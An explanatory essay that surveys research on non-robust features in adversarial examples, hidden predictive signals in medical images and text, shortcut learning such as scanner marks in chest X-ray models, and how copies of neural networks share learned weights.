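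Tiny changes to a picture can reverse a feature because they add up. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). A feature might be the sum of these numbers, with some counted as negative. Changing every number slightly in the direction that lowers the total has about 55 times the effect of raising or lowering each one at random by the same amount. So a feature spread thinly over a whole picture can survive ordinary noise and still be easy for an adversary to reverse.

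To find out whether such features carry information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they intended nothing else to predict the label. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they then picked a new class and used gradient descent on the pixels (not the network's weights) to find a very small change that made the network assign the picture to that class. They saved the altered picture with the new class as its label. To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled, and a picture of a dog might have the label "cat".

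They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. In one version, they chose each picture's new label at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule, so that all the dogs, for example, got the same wrong label. They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs.

| What the network trained on | Test score, CIFAR-10 | Test score, Restricted ImageNet |
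|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule produced lower scores than the random labels, but it gives better evidence, because a network that learned from visible shapes would score close to zero. If the rule relabeled every dog as a frog, for example, such a network would call dogs frogs in the test. The network trained under the rule was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, so it must have learned a good deal from the alterations.

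The test photographs were unaltered, so the same faint patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of dogs and frogs and help to tell them apart. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first network, learning to recognise them would not have helped with ordinary pictures.

### Objections and later tests

Some of the 63.3% probably comes from visible features. Nudging a picture towards "cat" can leave a faint trace that people would also recognise as catlike, and when the labels are random, even a faint trace helps to predict them. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a simple linear model on ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% with the random labels but only 6.81% with the fixed rule, which is worse than guessing, so the visible features were misleading in that case. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy under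 the fixed rule.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that a network trained on another network's wrong labels is learning from that other network. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, until it classified 63.1% of the test pictures correctly. He then used it to label the 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with their wrong labels and the pictures unaltered. A new network trained only on these mistakes scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. In another experiment, Wallace used a network trained to read handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A second network trained on the clothes with these labels then read real digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace calls this a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

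In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team agree that features pass from one network to the other, and say this is their own hypothesis. A half-trained network may call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green with frogs. A new network can learn the association from that mistake, and it will do better than chance on real frogs because the association is partly true. This seems a good answer, but Wallace's result still matters because it shows that a network can learn from wrong labels using patterns people can see, such as the color green. The surprising score alone would therefore not have shown that Ilyas and colleagues found hidden patterns. The evidence for that is that their alterations were too small to see.

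Some adversarial examples depend on the quirks of a single network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These alterations fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the usual kind. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the network trained on them scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs, because it had learned the visible shapes with the wrong labels. With the usual alterations, networks scored 23.7% or 33.2%, depending on how he limited the size of the alterations, so the 43.7% in the original experiment depends partly on its settings.

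Engstrom and colleagues reply that they did not mean to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also concede a weakness in their formal definition, which would count a visible feature such as furriness, combined with a useless, easily altered pattern, as a useful non-robust feature. But under the fixed rule, the alterations would flip only the useless pattern, and furriness would still point to the wrong class. A network that relied on such combinations would have done badly on ordinary photographs, so such combinations can't explain the result.

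Newer work supports this mixed picture. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with both random and fixed-rule labels, and the new networks again did well on ordinary photographs. They also looked for a way to distinguish alterations that use real patterns from those that exploit one network's quirks. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting values, and checked whether an alteration changed those networks' answers too. The smallest alterations often exploited quirks, while larger ones mostly used real patterns. Flipping, cropping or slightly rotating the altered pictures also helped distinguish the two kinds. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false class about 95% of the time, whereas about 86% of those built to fool a single network returned to the correct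 class.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) doubt that the patterns are worth calling features. They used training methods that need no labels, such as having a network fill in missing patches of a picture, and then measured how well a simple classifier could sort pictures using what the network had learned. In the worst case across four training methods, networks trained on CIFAR-10 pictures that contained only non-robust features reached 31% of the accuracy of networks trained on the original pictures, compared with 79% for robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training. Their results show that the patterns have narrow uses, but are weak evidence that the patterns carry no information about what a picture shows, because a pattern could help to tell cats from dogs without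 helping to fill in a missing patch.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trace adversarial examples to the way networks store features. A network can encode more features than it has numbers to store them in, which researchers call superposition. The features then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. An adversary can nudge many unrelated features a little, and the combined spillover makes the network label an image "cat" when it shows something else. In small artificial networks that had to fit 100 features into 20 numbers, more superposition made the networks easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only how this training affected superposition, which they had to measure indirectly.

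On this account, the mislabelled pictures can teach a network because the alterations contain mixtures of useful patterns. The main result would still hold, since the alterations would still carry information. But people might be able to see some of the patterns if they weren't mixed together.

Nobody has yet fully described the patterns that networks use to classify images. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, suggest that networks use correlations among three or more pixels at once. Pixels in photographs are correlated because brightness changes slowly within an object and jumps at its edges, at large and small scales alike. People use some of this structure to separate one object from another. In Batterman and Woodward's view, telling a cat from a dog takes more complicated correlations, which may not correspond to any category that people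 have, though they regard this as an open empirical question.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) assumes that non-robust features are weaker than visible ones but more numerous, much like the 1,001 cues. It builds this assumption into artificial data and does not measure it in photographs. There is also evidence that non-robust features affect networks' answers on unaltered pictures. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test photographs on which networks trained to resist adversarial changes do better than standard ones.

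### What people can see in altered pictures

People are somewhat sensitive to these alterations. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people pictures for less than a tenth of a second. Alterations designed to fool several networks at once also made people more likely to choose the wrong class. The alterations were fairly large, though, and the time limit may have kept people from using abilities they normally rely on.

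In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of a picture, with no time limit, and asked which was more catlike. Neither looked like a cat, but one had been altered to push neural networks towards classifying it as a cat. People chose that version more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The effect was small, but it suggests that people take in some of the information that networks use without being able to report it.

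Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that participants guessed well above chance for most of the images. Many of these images were bold abstract patterns that a network had misclassified as objects, so people could easily see the patterns. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that people and networks agreed only weakly, and that the agreement depended on which images and alternative labels the experimenters had chosen.

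The difference between what people and networks can perceive is probably one of degree. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* suggests that people may lack the visual acuity, or may be unable to take in fine patterns spread across a whole picture. An instrument could make up for poor acuity, but it is less clear what could help someone combine thousands of faint patterns at once, other than a computer that does it for them.

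### Sex and race in medical images

Medical images also contain non-robust features. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*) repeated the relabelling experiment on five medical image sets. Networks trained only on the altered, relabelled images scored 59.24% on one set, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on a pneumonia set, where guessing would give 50%. Mouton and colleagues picked the new labels at random, so faint traces of visible features may have raised these scores, as Goh found for CIFAR-10.

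The researchers also trained networks to rely mainly on robust features. On the first of these datasets, accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08%, so the non-robust features seem to add information that the visible ones lack. However, the images were only 32 pixels across, much smaller than those doctors use. The advantage also generally disappeared when the researchers blurred the images or changed their contrast.

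Neural networks can find information in medical images that doctors did not know was there. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. Eye doctors, who look at such photographs every day, had no known way to tell a man's retina from a woman's. The networks did so with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also estimated age to within 3.26 years on average, but were much worse at telling whether a patient smoked, with a score of 0.71.

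Poplin and colleagues mapped the parts of each photograph that most influenced a prediction. The maps highlighted anatomical features such as the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. This suggests that the network was using features of the eye rather than marks left by the camera, but the maps don't show which properties of those features the predictions depended on.

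In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell sex from retinal photographs. They studied maps of the image areas that influenced its predictions and wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female retinas differ. Nine held up on a second set of photographs, and five of those held up again on a third. In male eyes, for example, the blood vessels were longer on average and had more branches, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

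The researchers then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who had at first done no better than chance and did clearly better after the training. So the information was visible, and people could use at least part of it once someone told them where to look. The signs are differences between male and female averages, so each is only a weak clue to any one patient's sex. A network can combine all the clues it finds, rather than only the few a doctor can weigh.

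Networks' ability to predict self-reported race from medical images has been harder to explain. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do this, and the networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest and other X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. Radiologists knew of no sign of race in these images, and self-reported race is a social category, so it was not obvious that the images contained any information about it.

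The researchers tested the most likely explanations one at a time. Body mass index predicted race with a score of only 0.55, and patients' diseases predicted it with a score of 0.61. Bone density might also differ between groups, and dense bone appears bright on an X-ray, so the researchers removed the information in the brightest pixels. The networks still scored about 0.95 at recognising Black patients. They could also predict race from parts of an image, and from images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

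These controls make it unlikely that any single obvious cue explains the result. They are less able to rule out a combination of many weak cues, because cues that score 0.55 or 0.61 alone can score far higher together if their errors don't overlap too much.

Some of the cues that networks use to predict a patient's race may come from how staff took the X-ray. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, Lotter (2024) studied two widely used collections of chest X-rays and found that technical settings, such as the range of contrast and how tightly the picture frames the chest, influenced the networks' predictions. This influence partly reflected differences in how the hospitals had X-rayed different groups of patients.

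Lotter thinks many factors probably contribute, so this explanation is only partial. But it changes what the result means, because a pattern that comes from a machine's settings carries real information, in that it predicts the label, but may not reflect anything about the patient's body. This matters for diagnostic models, which can rely on race or the scanner instead of the disease.

### Authors behind ordinary text

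Text also reveals more than its writers intend. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer traits such as age, sex, income and place of residence. One of their examples is a comment about waiting at an intersection to make a "hook turn", a way of turning across traffic associated with Melbourne, which suggests that the writer lives there. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-4, got about 85% of the traits right on its first guess.

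Staab and colleagues got the correct answers from human readers, who had gone through the same comments with the help of a search engine. The model's 85% accuracy therefore measures how often it agreed with careful people, and does not show that it found anything people could not. The model was about 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper, so this route is unavailable to humans only in the weakest sense, that of scale.

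An author's style may contain signals that readers do not notice. In the 1960s the statistician Frederick Mosteller and a colleague counted common words in the *Federalist Papers*, a set of anonymous essays from the 1780s, to study whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written the disputed ones. Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every thousand words, and Madison hardly ever used it. Few readers would notice such a habit, but the counts for many words together pointed strongly to Madison. People can use this method with pencil and paper once they have thought of counting words.

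*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that gives a language model the text of a news article along with measurements of its style, and the model reasons about who wrote it. Zhang and Zhang report high accuracy on large collections of articles. They also use the model's reasoning to rewrite an article so that its author is harder to identify but its meaning stays the same, which suggests that much of the signal is in the article's style.

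*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) compares a language model with people at identifying who wrote a scientific paper. Double-blind review hides authors' names from reviewers. Given only a title and an abstract, the model had to pick the true author from five candidates in related fields. It was right 42.34% of the time, compared with 11% for people.

The 31-point gap probably overstates the model's advantage over a good reader. Random guessing among five candidates would be right 20% of the time, and the people did worse than that. The model still scored about twice the chance rate, with very little text to work from. But a language model may have seen a published paper and its author's name during training, and could then recall the author without inferring anything from the writing. The cleanest test would use papers written after the model's training ended and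 compare the model with colleagues who know the candidates' work.

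## When such signals mislead

A signal too faint for people to notice can be real but indicate something other than what it seems to. The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a retired teacher in Berlin, exhibited in the early 1900s as able to do arithmetic. Someone posed a sum, and Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. He was usually right even when strangers asked the questions, so a deliberate trick seemed unlikely. In separate tests, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions to which they did not know the answer, and put blinkers on Hans so he could not see the questioner. Hans mostly failed both tests. People who knew the answer tensed slightly as they followed the taps and relaxed when the count was right, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw them relax.

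Nobody had noticed these movements, not even the people who made them. Hans had picked up information that people had missed, but it was about his questioners, not sums.

### Why learners take the easiest cue

Training rewards a network for right answers, whatever cue produces them. Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network could learn into nested groups. Some of the rules that fit the training data also work on new examples of the same kind, and shortcuts are the rules in this smaller group that fail when conditions change. A network could classify their pictures of stars and moons by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three rules work on new pictures made in the same way, so the usual test on a random part of the data can't distinguish them.

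Suppose a hospital trains a network on chest scans, half of them from patients with a lung disease. One scanner leaves a mark on its images, and the mark matches the diagnosis in 95% of the scans because that scanner is used in the ward with the sickest patients. A true sign of disease in the lung matches the diagnosis in 85%. A network that relies on the mark would be 95% accurate at this hospital but only 50% accurate at another where the mark is uninformative. A reader who relies on the lung sign would be 85% accurate at both. Someone who compared them only on the first hospital's scans would choose the network, even though it does much worse at the second.

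One might expect a network to use both cues and beat either. But if the two cues err independently, then in the scans where they disagree the mark is right this often:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.15}{0.95 \times 0.15 + 0.05 \times 0.85} \approx 0.77$$

The most accurate policy at the first hospital is always to give the answer the mark indicates. The lung sign can change the network's confidence but never its answer, so a network that weighs both cues correctly there still scores 50% at the second hospital.

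Learning the mark also slows the learning of the lung sign. If each cue is coded as +1 or −1, then under the −log p loss each scan pushes on a cue's weight in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right answer. At the start, p is 0.5 for every scan, and the average push on the lung sign's weight is 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.35. Once the network's weight on the mark matches the mark's reliability, the average of 1 − p is 0.095, and the push falls to about 0.067, a fifth of what it was.

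According to Geirhos and colleagues, which cue a network learns first depends on its design, training data, loss function and optimisation method, as well as on how well the cue predicts. Gradient descent tends to favour simple functions, and the usual loss for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. A network's design can also rule out a shortcut. For example, a convolutional network could not have sorted the stars and moons by location, because it looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture.

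Mathematical guarantees about learning offer little protection here. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain that the classical theory limits the gap

$$\left| L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) - L_S(h) \right|$$

where L_S(h) is the share of training examples that model h gets wrong and L_D(h) is its chance of error on a new example from the same source D. A second hospital is a different source, so the limit does not apply to it. For networks as large as today's, the classical limit is too loose to be useful even within one source. Many researchers say instead that training picks out simple models and that simple models do well on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to its performance on new data. The scanner mark is about as simple as a cue can be.

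More scans from the same ward would only reinforce the network's reliance on the mark. Scans from a second hospital might help. If the training data came equally from both hospitals in the example, the mark would be right in 72.5% of scans overall, and the lung sign would be more accurate. But this works only if the network can't distinguish between the hospitals. If it can, it will do best by using the mark at the first hospital and the lung sign at the second, which gives an overall accuracy of 90%.

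### Networks that recognised the hospital

Real networks can tell very accurately which hospital system an X-ray came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained to identify the source was right for 99.95% of the NIH scans and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai scans. One of its cues was a metal token that staff place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. It did not need the token, because most regions of an NIH scan were enough on their own to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

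The hospital a scan came from was also a strong clue to the diagnosis. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of scans were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, a ranking score on which random guessing scores 0.5. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH scans.

A network trained on scans from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new scans from the two together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. On scans from Indiana it scored 0.815, higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 of networks trained on a single source, though Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to be sure of the ranking. Pooling the hospitals' scans may not have made the network worse at finding pneumonia, but it did make the network look much better than it was.

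To test whether different pneumonia rates at the two hospitals caused this, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new scans from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
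| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates of disease, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. The more unequal the rates, the better it scored at the training hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. In the most unequal sets, the hospital's name alone would give an AUC of about 0.76. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of natural data because the researchers varied the usefulness of the cue while holding the sources, the size of each set and the overall rate of disease constant.

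The problem can persist even when a network is trained at a single hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency scans without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the hospital's archive stored one maker's scans with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they later inspected the images by hand.

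### COVID-19 models and the letters on the film

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models the same way. The positive scans were 408 images that others had collected, mostly from figures in scientific papers. The 112,120 negative scans all came from one American hospital, and most dated from before the disease existed. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis.

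The networks did well on new scans from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on scans from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish scans, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from the same region. Those networks also did well on scans from the source they were trained on and poorly on scans from elsewhere, and simpler networks did no better.

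To find out which features the networks relied on, the team edited the scans. X-rays carry a letter or token that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the collections. In one pair of scans, swapping these markers raised the network's odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about a million for the healthy patient and lowered them by a factor of about 280 for the sick patient. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the picture also raised the odds, because patients in the positive collection tended to sit higher in the frame.

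The team also trained a second kind of network to make negative scans look positive. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs as well as the markers, so the data did contain true signs of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the first networks' performance came from such signs. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcuts as a major reason.

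### What knees reveal about beer

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to tell from a knee X-ray whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans, a task the researchers thought should be impossible. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from a long-running American study of arthritis. According to Medical Independent (2025), the AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, and Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the researchers' view that the results were not "mere chance".

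The networks probably relied on things that X-rays do reveal. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn what year an X-ray was from. If clinics in different places used different machines, and people in those places ate and drank differently, a network could use signs of the machine to predict what a patient ate and drank.

Hill and colleagues seem right that their models found no hidden truth about beer in the knee. But "impossible" is a little strong. Men have larger knees on average and, in many countries, drink more beer, so part of the signal could come from the body and hold up at other hospitals. Such a prediction would be reliable, but a doctor couldn't learn from it what beer does to knees.

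### Demographic cues in diagnosis

Networks can also use a patient's sex, age or race as a cue to disease, and *SHORTKIT-ML* lists such traits among the shortcuts in medical imaging. A network may detect a trait without basing its diagnosis on it. But if it does use the trait, and one group had the disease less often in the training data, the network may lower its score for everyone in that group and miss the members who are sick.

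Hiding the trait from the network does not necessarily help. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that learned to prefer men from past hiring decisions. Removing applicants' names did not eliminate the bias, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of an all-women's college. With an X-ray, there may be no single detail to remove, because the signs of sex or race may be spread over the whole image.

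Developers can instead correct the scores afterwards, but a correction that works at one hospital may fail at another. If a network scores scans from 0 to 100 and its scores are 10 points too low for Black patients, developers might add 10 points to those patients' scores so that the network misses the same share of sick patients in each group. Lotter's study of chest X-rays found that some of the signal for race comes from how staff take the picture, which varies between hospitals. At a hospital with different settings, the scores might be only 4 points too low, and the same correction would make them 6 points too high. Developers therefore have to measure the bias again at each hospital.

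A network that barely encodes race should need less correction, which may make it a safer choice for a hospital that has not yet tested it. But it loses some accuracy where a trait actually changes the chance of disease, as age often does. That loss may be small in a clinic, because the doctor already knows the patient's age.

### Do larger models outgrow shortcuts?

Most of these networks were small and trained for one task. Large models are trained on far more varied pictures and text from the internet, which might weaken the effect of any single misleading cue.

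Geirhos and colleagues were doubtful about such signals in 2020, because systematic biases remained in very large datasets and image networks relied heavily on texture. A standard network classified a picture of a cat as an elephant when the cat's fur had been replaced with elephant skin. BERT, an early language model, beat chance at picking the right line of argument partly by using the presence of the word "not", and dropped to chance when researchers removed such cues from the test. Changing the training pictures so that texture no longer predicted the answer reduced the image networks' reliance on it, so that reliance was not permanent.

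*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match pictures to written descriptions. In one test, the models judged whether a celebrity had blonde hair, with the person's gender as the misleading cue. In a harder test, they told city cars from country cars, with two misleading cues, the background and an added object such as a cow or a traffic light. The researchers scored each model on the combination it handled worst, for example a pickup truck on a city street beside a traffic light.

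Larger models were better at ordinary recognition, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy (1 would mean that the larger model was always more accurate). The correlation fell to 0.48 with one misleading cue and to 0.05 with two. In comparisons where only size differed, larger models gained an average of 2.6 points on ordinary recognition and lost an average of 4.2 on the cars. On the cars, the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so it is safer to conclude that size did not help than that it hurt.

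Ordinary accuracy poorly predicted how well models would do on the worst combination of cars. Two models that both scored about 83% on ordinary recognition scored 86.4% and 31.2% there.

Training data mattered more than model size. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the cars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to the filtering. Some of it may come from differences in model design, but comparisons between more similar models also favored the filtered data. The largest model in the study had 3.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots are thought to have, so the result may not extend to them.

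*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested larger systems that answer questions about pictures. Extra training on artificial examples made them better at resisting misleading cues they had not seen before, but worse overall. The paper suggests that the models may fundamentally rely on shortcuts. A less gloomy reading is that most cues are right most of the time, so a model that stops using them will lose points on ordinary questions, just as a network that switched from the scanner mark to the lung sign would drop from 95% to 85% at its own hospital.

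*PragMatch* (2026) cites work by Chi and colleagues in which models beat chance on questions about diagrams even after the researchers removed the diagrams. The models must have used the wording of the questions and answers, or what they already knew of the subject. *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists studies that found text-only models were swayed by how common a label is and by the prompt's wording, format and order of material.

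Newer language models may well rely less on cues in wording and format. But rising scores on standard tests can't show this, because a model can also raise its score by using those cues better. To find out, researchers would have to reorder the answers, reword the questions or remove any accompanying picture, and measure how far the score falls.

### Telling a shortcut from a discovery

Pfungst settled whether Hans could count by changing the conditions so that a horse that could count would behave differently from one that watched people. Researchers test networks in much the same way.

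The most common test for a shortcut is to try the network at a new site. A large drop in performance suggests a shortcut, but it can have other causes, such as the new hospital defining the disease differently. At Mount Sinai, for instance, pneumonia was labeled as present even when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. DeGrave and colleagues checked for this by counting a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and performance still dropped.

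Passing the test is not conclusive either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which staff had taken the X-ray, at both old and new hospitals. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a network can use sex as a shortcut and still score well.

Another test is to remove the cue, or everything else. *Mask of Truth* describes an experiment that covered parts of medical images. If a network can still diagnose a chest disease when the lungs are hidden, it must be using something outside them. This exposed shortcuts in chest X-rays. The scores gave no sign of a shortcut when a network diagnosed glaucoma from photographs of the eye, but the paper warns that a network may look at the right part of a picture and still use the wrong feature.

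Researchers can also check the data before anyone relies on a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that were each built to respond to one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these "detectives" can separate positive scans from negative ones, a model could use that cue as a shortcut. The detectives found both cues in COVIDx, a popular public set of COVID-19 scans, and neither in three sets that medical professionals assembled. This method finds only the cues that somebody thought to look for.

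Setting two cues against each other gives clearer results. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies this to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Let T be the task in the instruction and Z an irrelevant visual cue. In training the two go together, which the paper writes as

$$I_{\text{train}}(T;Z) > 0$$

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one tells about the other. The test then pairs the instruction for task A with the cue for task B. A robot that does A is following the instruction. A robot that attempts B is following the cue, and the paper counts how often this happens separately from other failures. The distinction is useful, because a robot that drops the object may only be clumsy.

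*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested image networks on conflicts of this kind, including photographs of birds against backgrounds that did not match the species. Networks trained with guidance from verbal descriptions did better than ordinary networks on these bird photographs.

None of these tests shows that a network responds to the disease itself. Showing that requires a comparison in which the disease changes and everything else stays the same. A hospital could scan the same patients on the same machine before and after they recover from pneumonia. The network's answer should change if it relies on the state of the lungs, but not if it relies on signs of the ward. For beer, researchers could ask a random half of the drinkers in a study to give it up for a year and then take new X-rays. If the network still labelled the abstainers as drinkers, it would be responding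 to something associated with drinking rather than to the beer itself, unless beer had left a lasting mark on the knee.

### People take shortcuts too

People rely on shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a student who memorises a history chapter and does well in a multiple-choice exam but could not explain the events. People also recognise an object faster in scenery where they expect to find it. But their recognition seems to suffer much less than a machine's when that scenery is missing, because they have also learned what the object looks like.

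People are also poor at noticing when someone else is using a shortcut. They tend to assume that a system that matches human performance must work in a human way. Geirhos and colleagues propose not crediting a machine with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its performance. They adapted this rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who advised against crediting an animal with a higher mental process when a lower one would explain its behaviour. The rule is a sensible starting point, but applied too strictly it would lead people to dismiss real discoveries, since any unfamiliar cue can look like a shortcut until somebody tests it. Some of the signs of sex in the retina seemed no more plausible than signs of beer drinking in a knee X-ray, yet they held up on new photographs.

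A cue can also be useful without being a cause. Sailors were right to watch for a falling barometer, even though it does not cause storms. Whether a cue is useful depends on what the prediction is for. A hospital manager estimating next week's pneumonia cases can reasonably let a model use the ward and the type of scanner. A doctor deciding whether to treat one patient already knows the ward, and needs to learn what the scan of the lungs adds to that.

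Zech and colleagues describe a cue that could be reliable at every hospital and still be dangerous. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A network could learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse, and might then pass every test on scans from other hospitals. In an emergency department, where new patients have not yet been treated, it would tend to miss collapsed lungs in patients who still needed a tube.

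## How machines pass on what they have learned

A hospital that has trained a network to find collapsed lungs can send copies of it to a thousand other hospitals. If the original has learned to detect chest tubes instead, every copy will make the same mistake.

Copies of a network can also learn separately and then combine what they have learned. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, considers this one of the great advantages machines have over people.

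### Averaging what copies learn

Hinton argues that a biological learner's knowledge depends on the quirks of its own body, so it dies with the learner. A younger learner can acquire that knowledge only by imitating the older one's outputs, and Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process". Many digital computers, however, can run exactly the same network, so the copies can train on different data and average the changes to their weights. According to Stellar Moments' notes on one of his talks, he compares this to a thousand students who each take a different university course and all end up knowing the content of all thousand.

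A tiny model that predicts how many minutes a walk will take can illustrate one step of averaging. It multiplies the distance in kilometres by one weight and the climb in hundreds of metres by another, then adds the results. Two copies of the model start with both weights at 10.

Copy A is trained on a flat 2 km walk that took 24 minutes. It predicted 20 minutes, 4 too few. Copy B is trained on a 1 km walk with a 100-metre climb that took 28 minutes. It also predicted 20 minutes, 8 too few. If the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1, each weight changes by 0.1 times the shortfall times the input that the weight multiplies.

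| | Change to distance weight | Change to climb weight |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.1 × 4 × 0 = 0 |
| Copy B | 0.1 × 8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.1 × 8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both copies now have the same two weights, 10.8 and 10.4. Copy A's training data included no hills, but its prediction for the hilly walk has risen from 20 minutes to 21.2, which is closer to the actual time.

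A single model that studied both walks together would have made exactly the same change, because the slope of an average loss is the average of the slopes:

$$\nabla\,\tfrac{1}{2}(L_A + L_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\nabla L_A + \nabla L_B)$$

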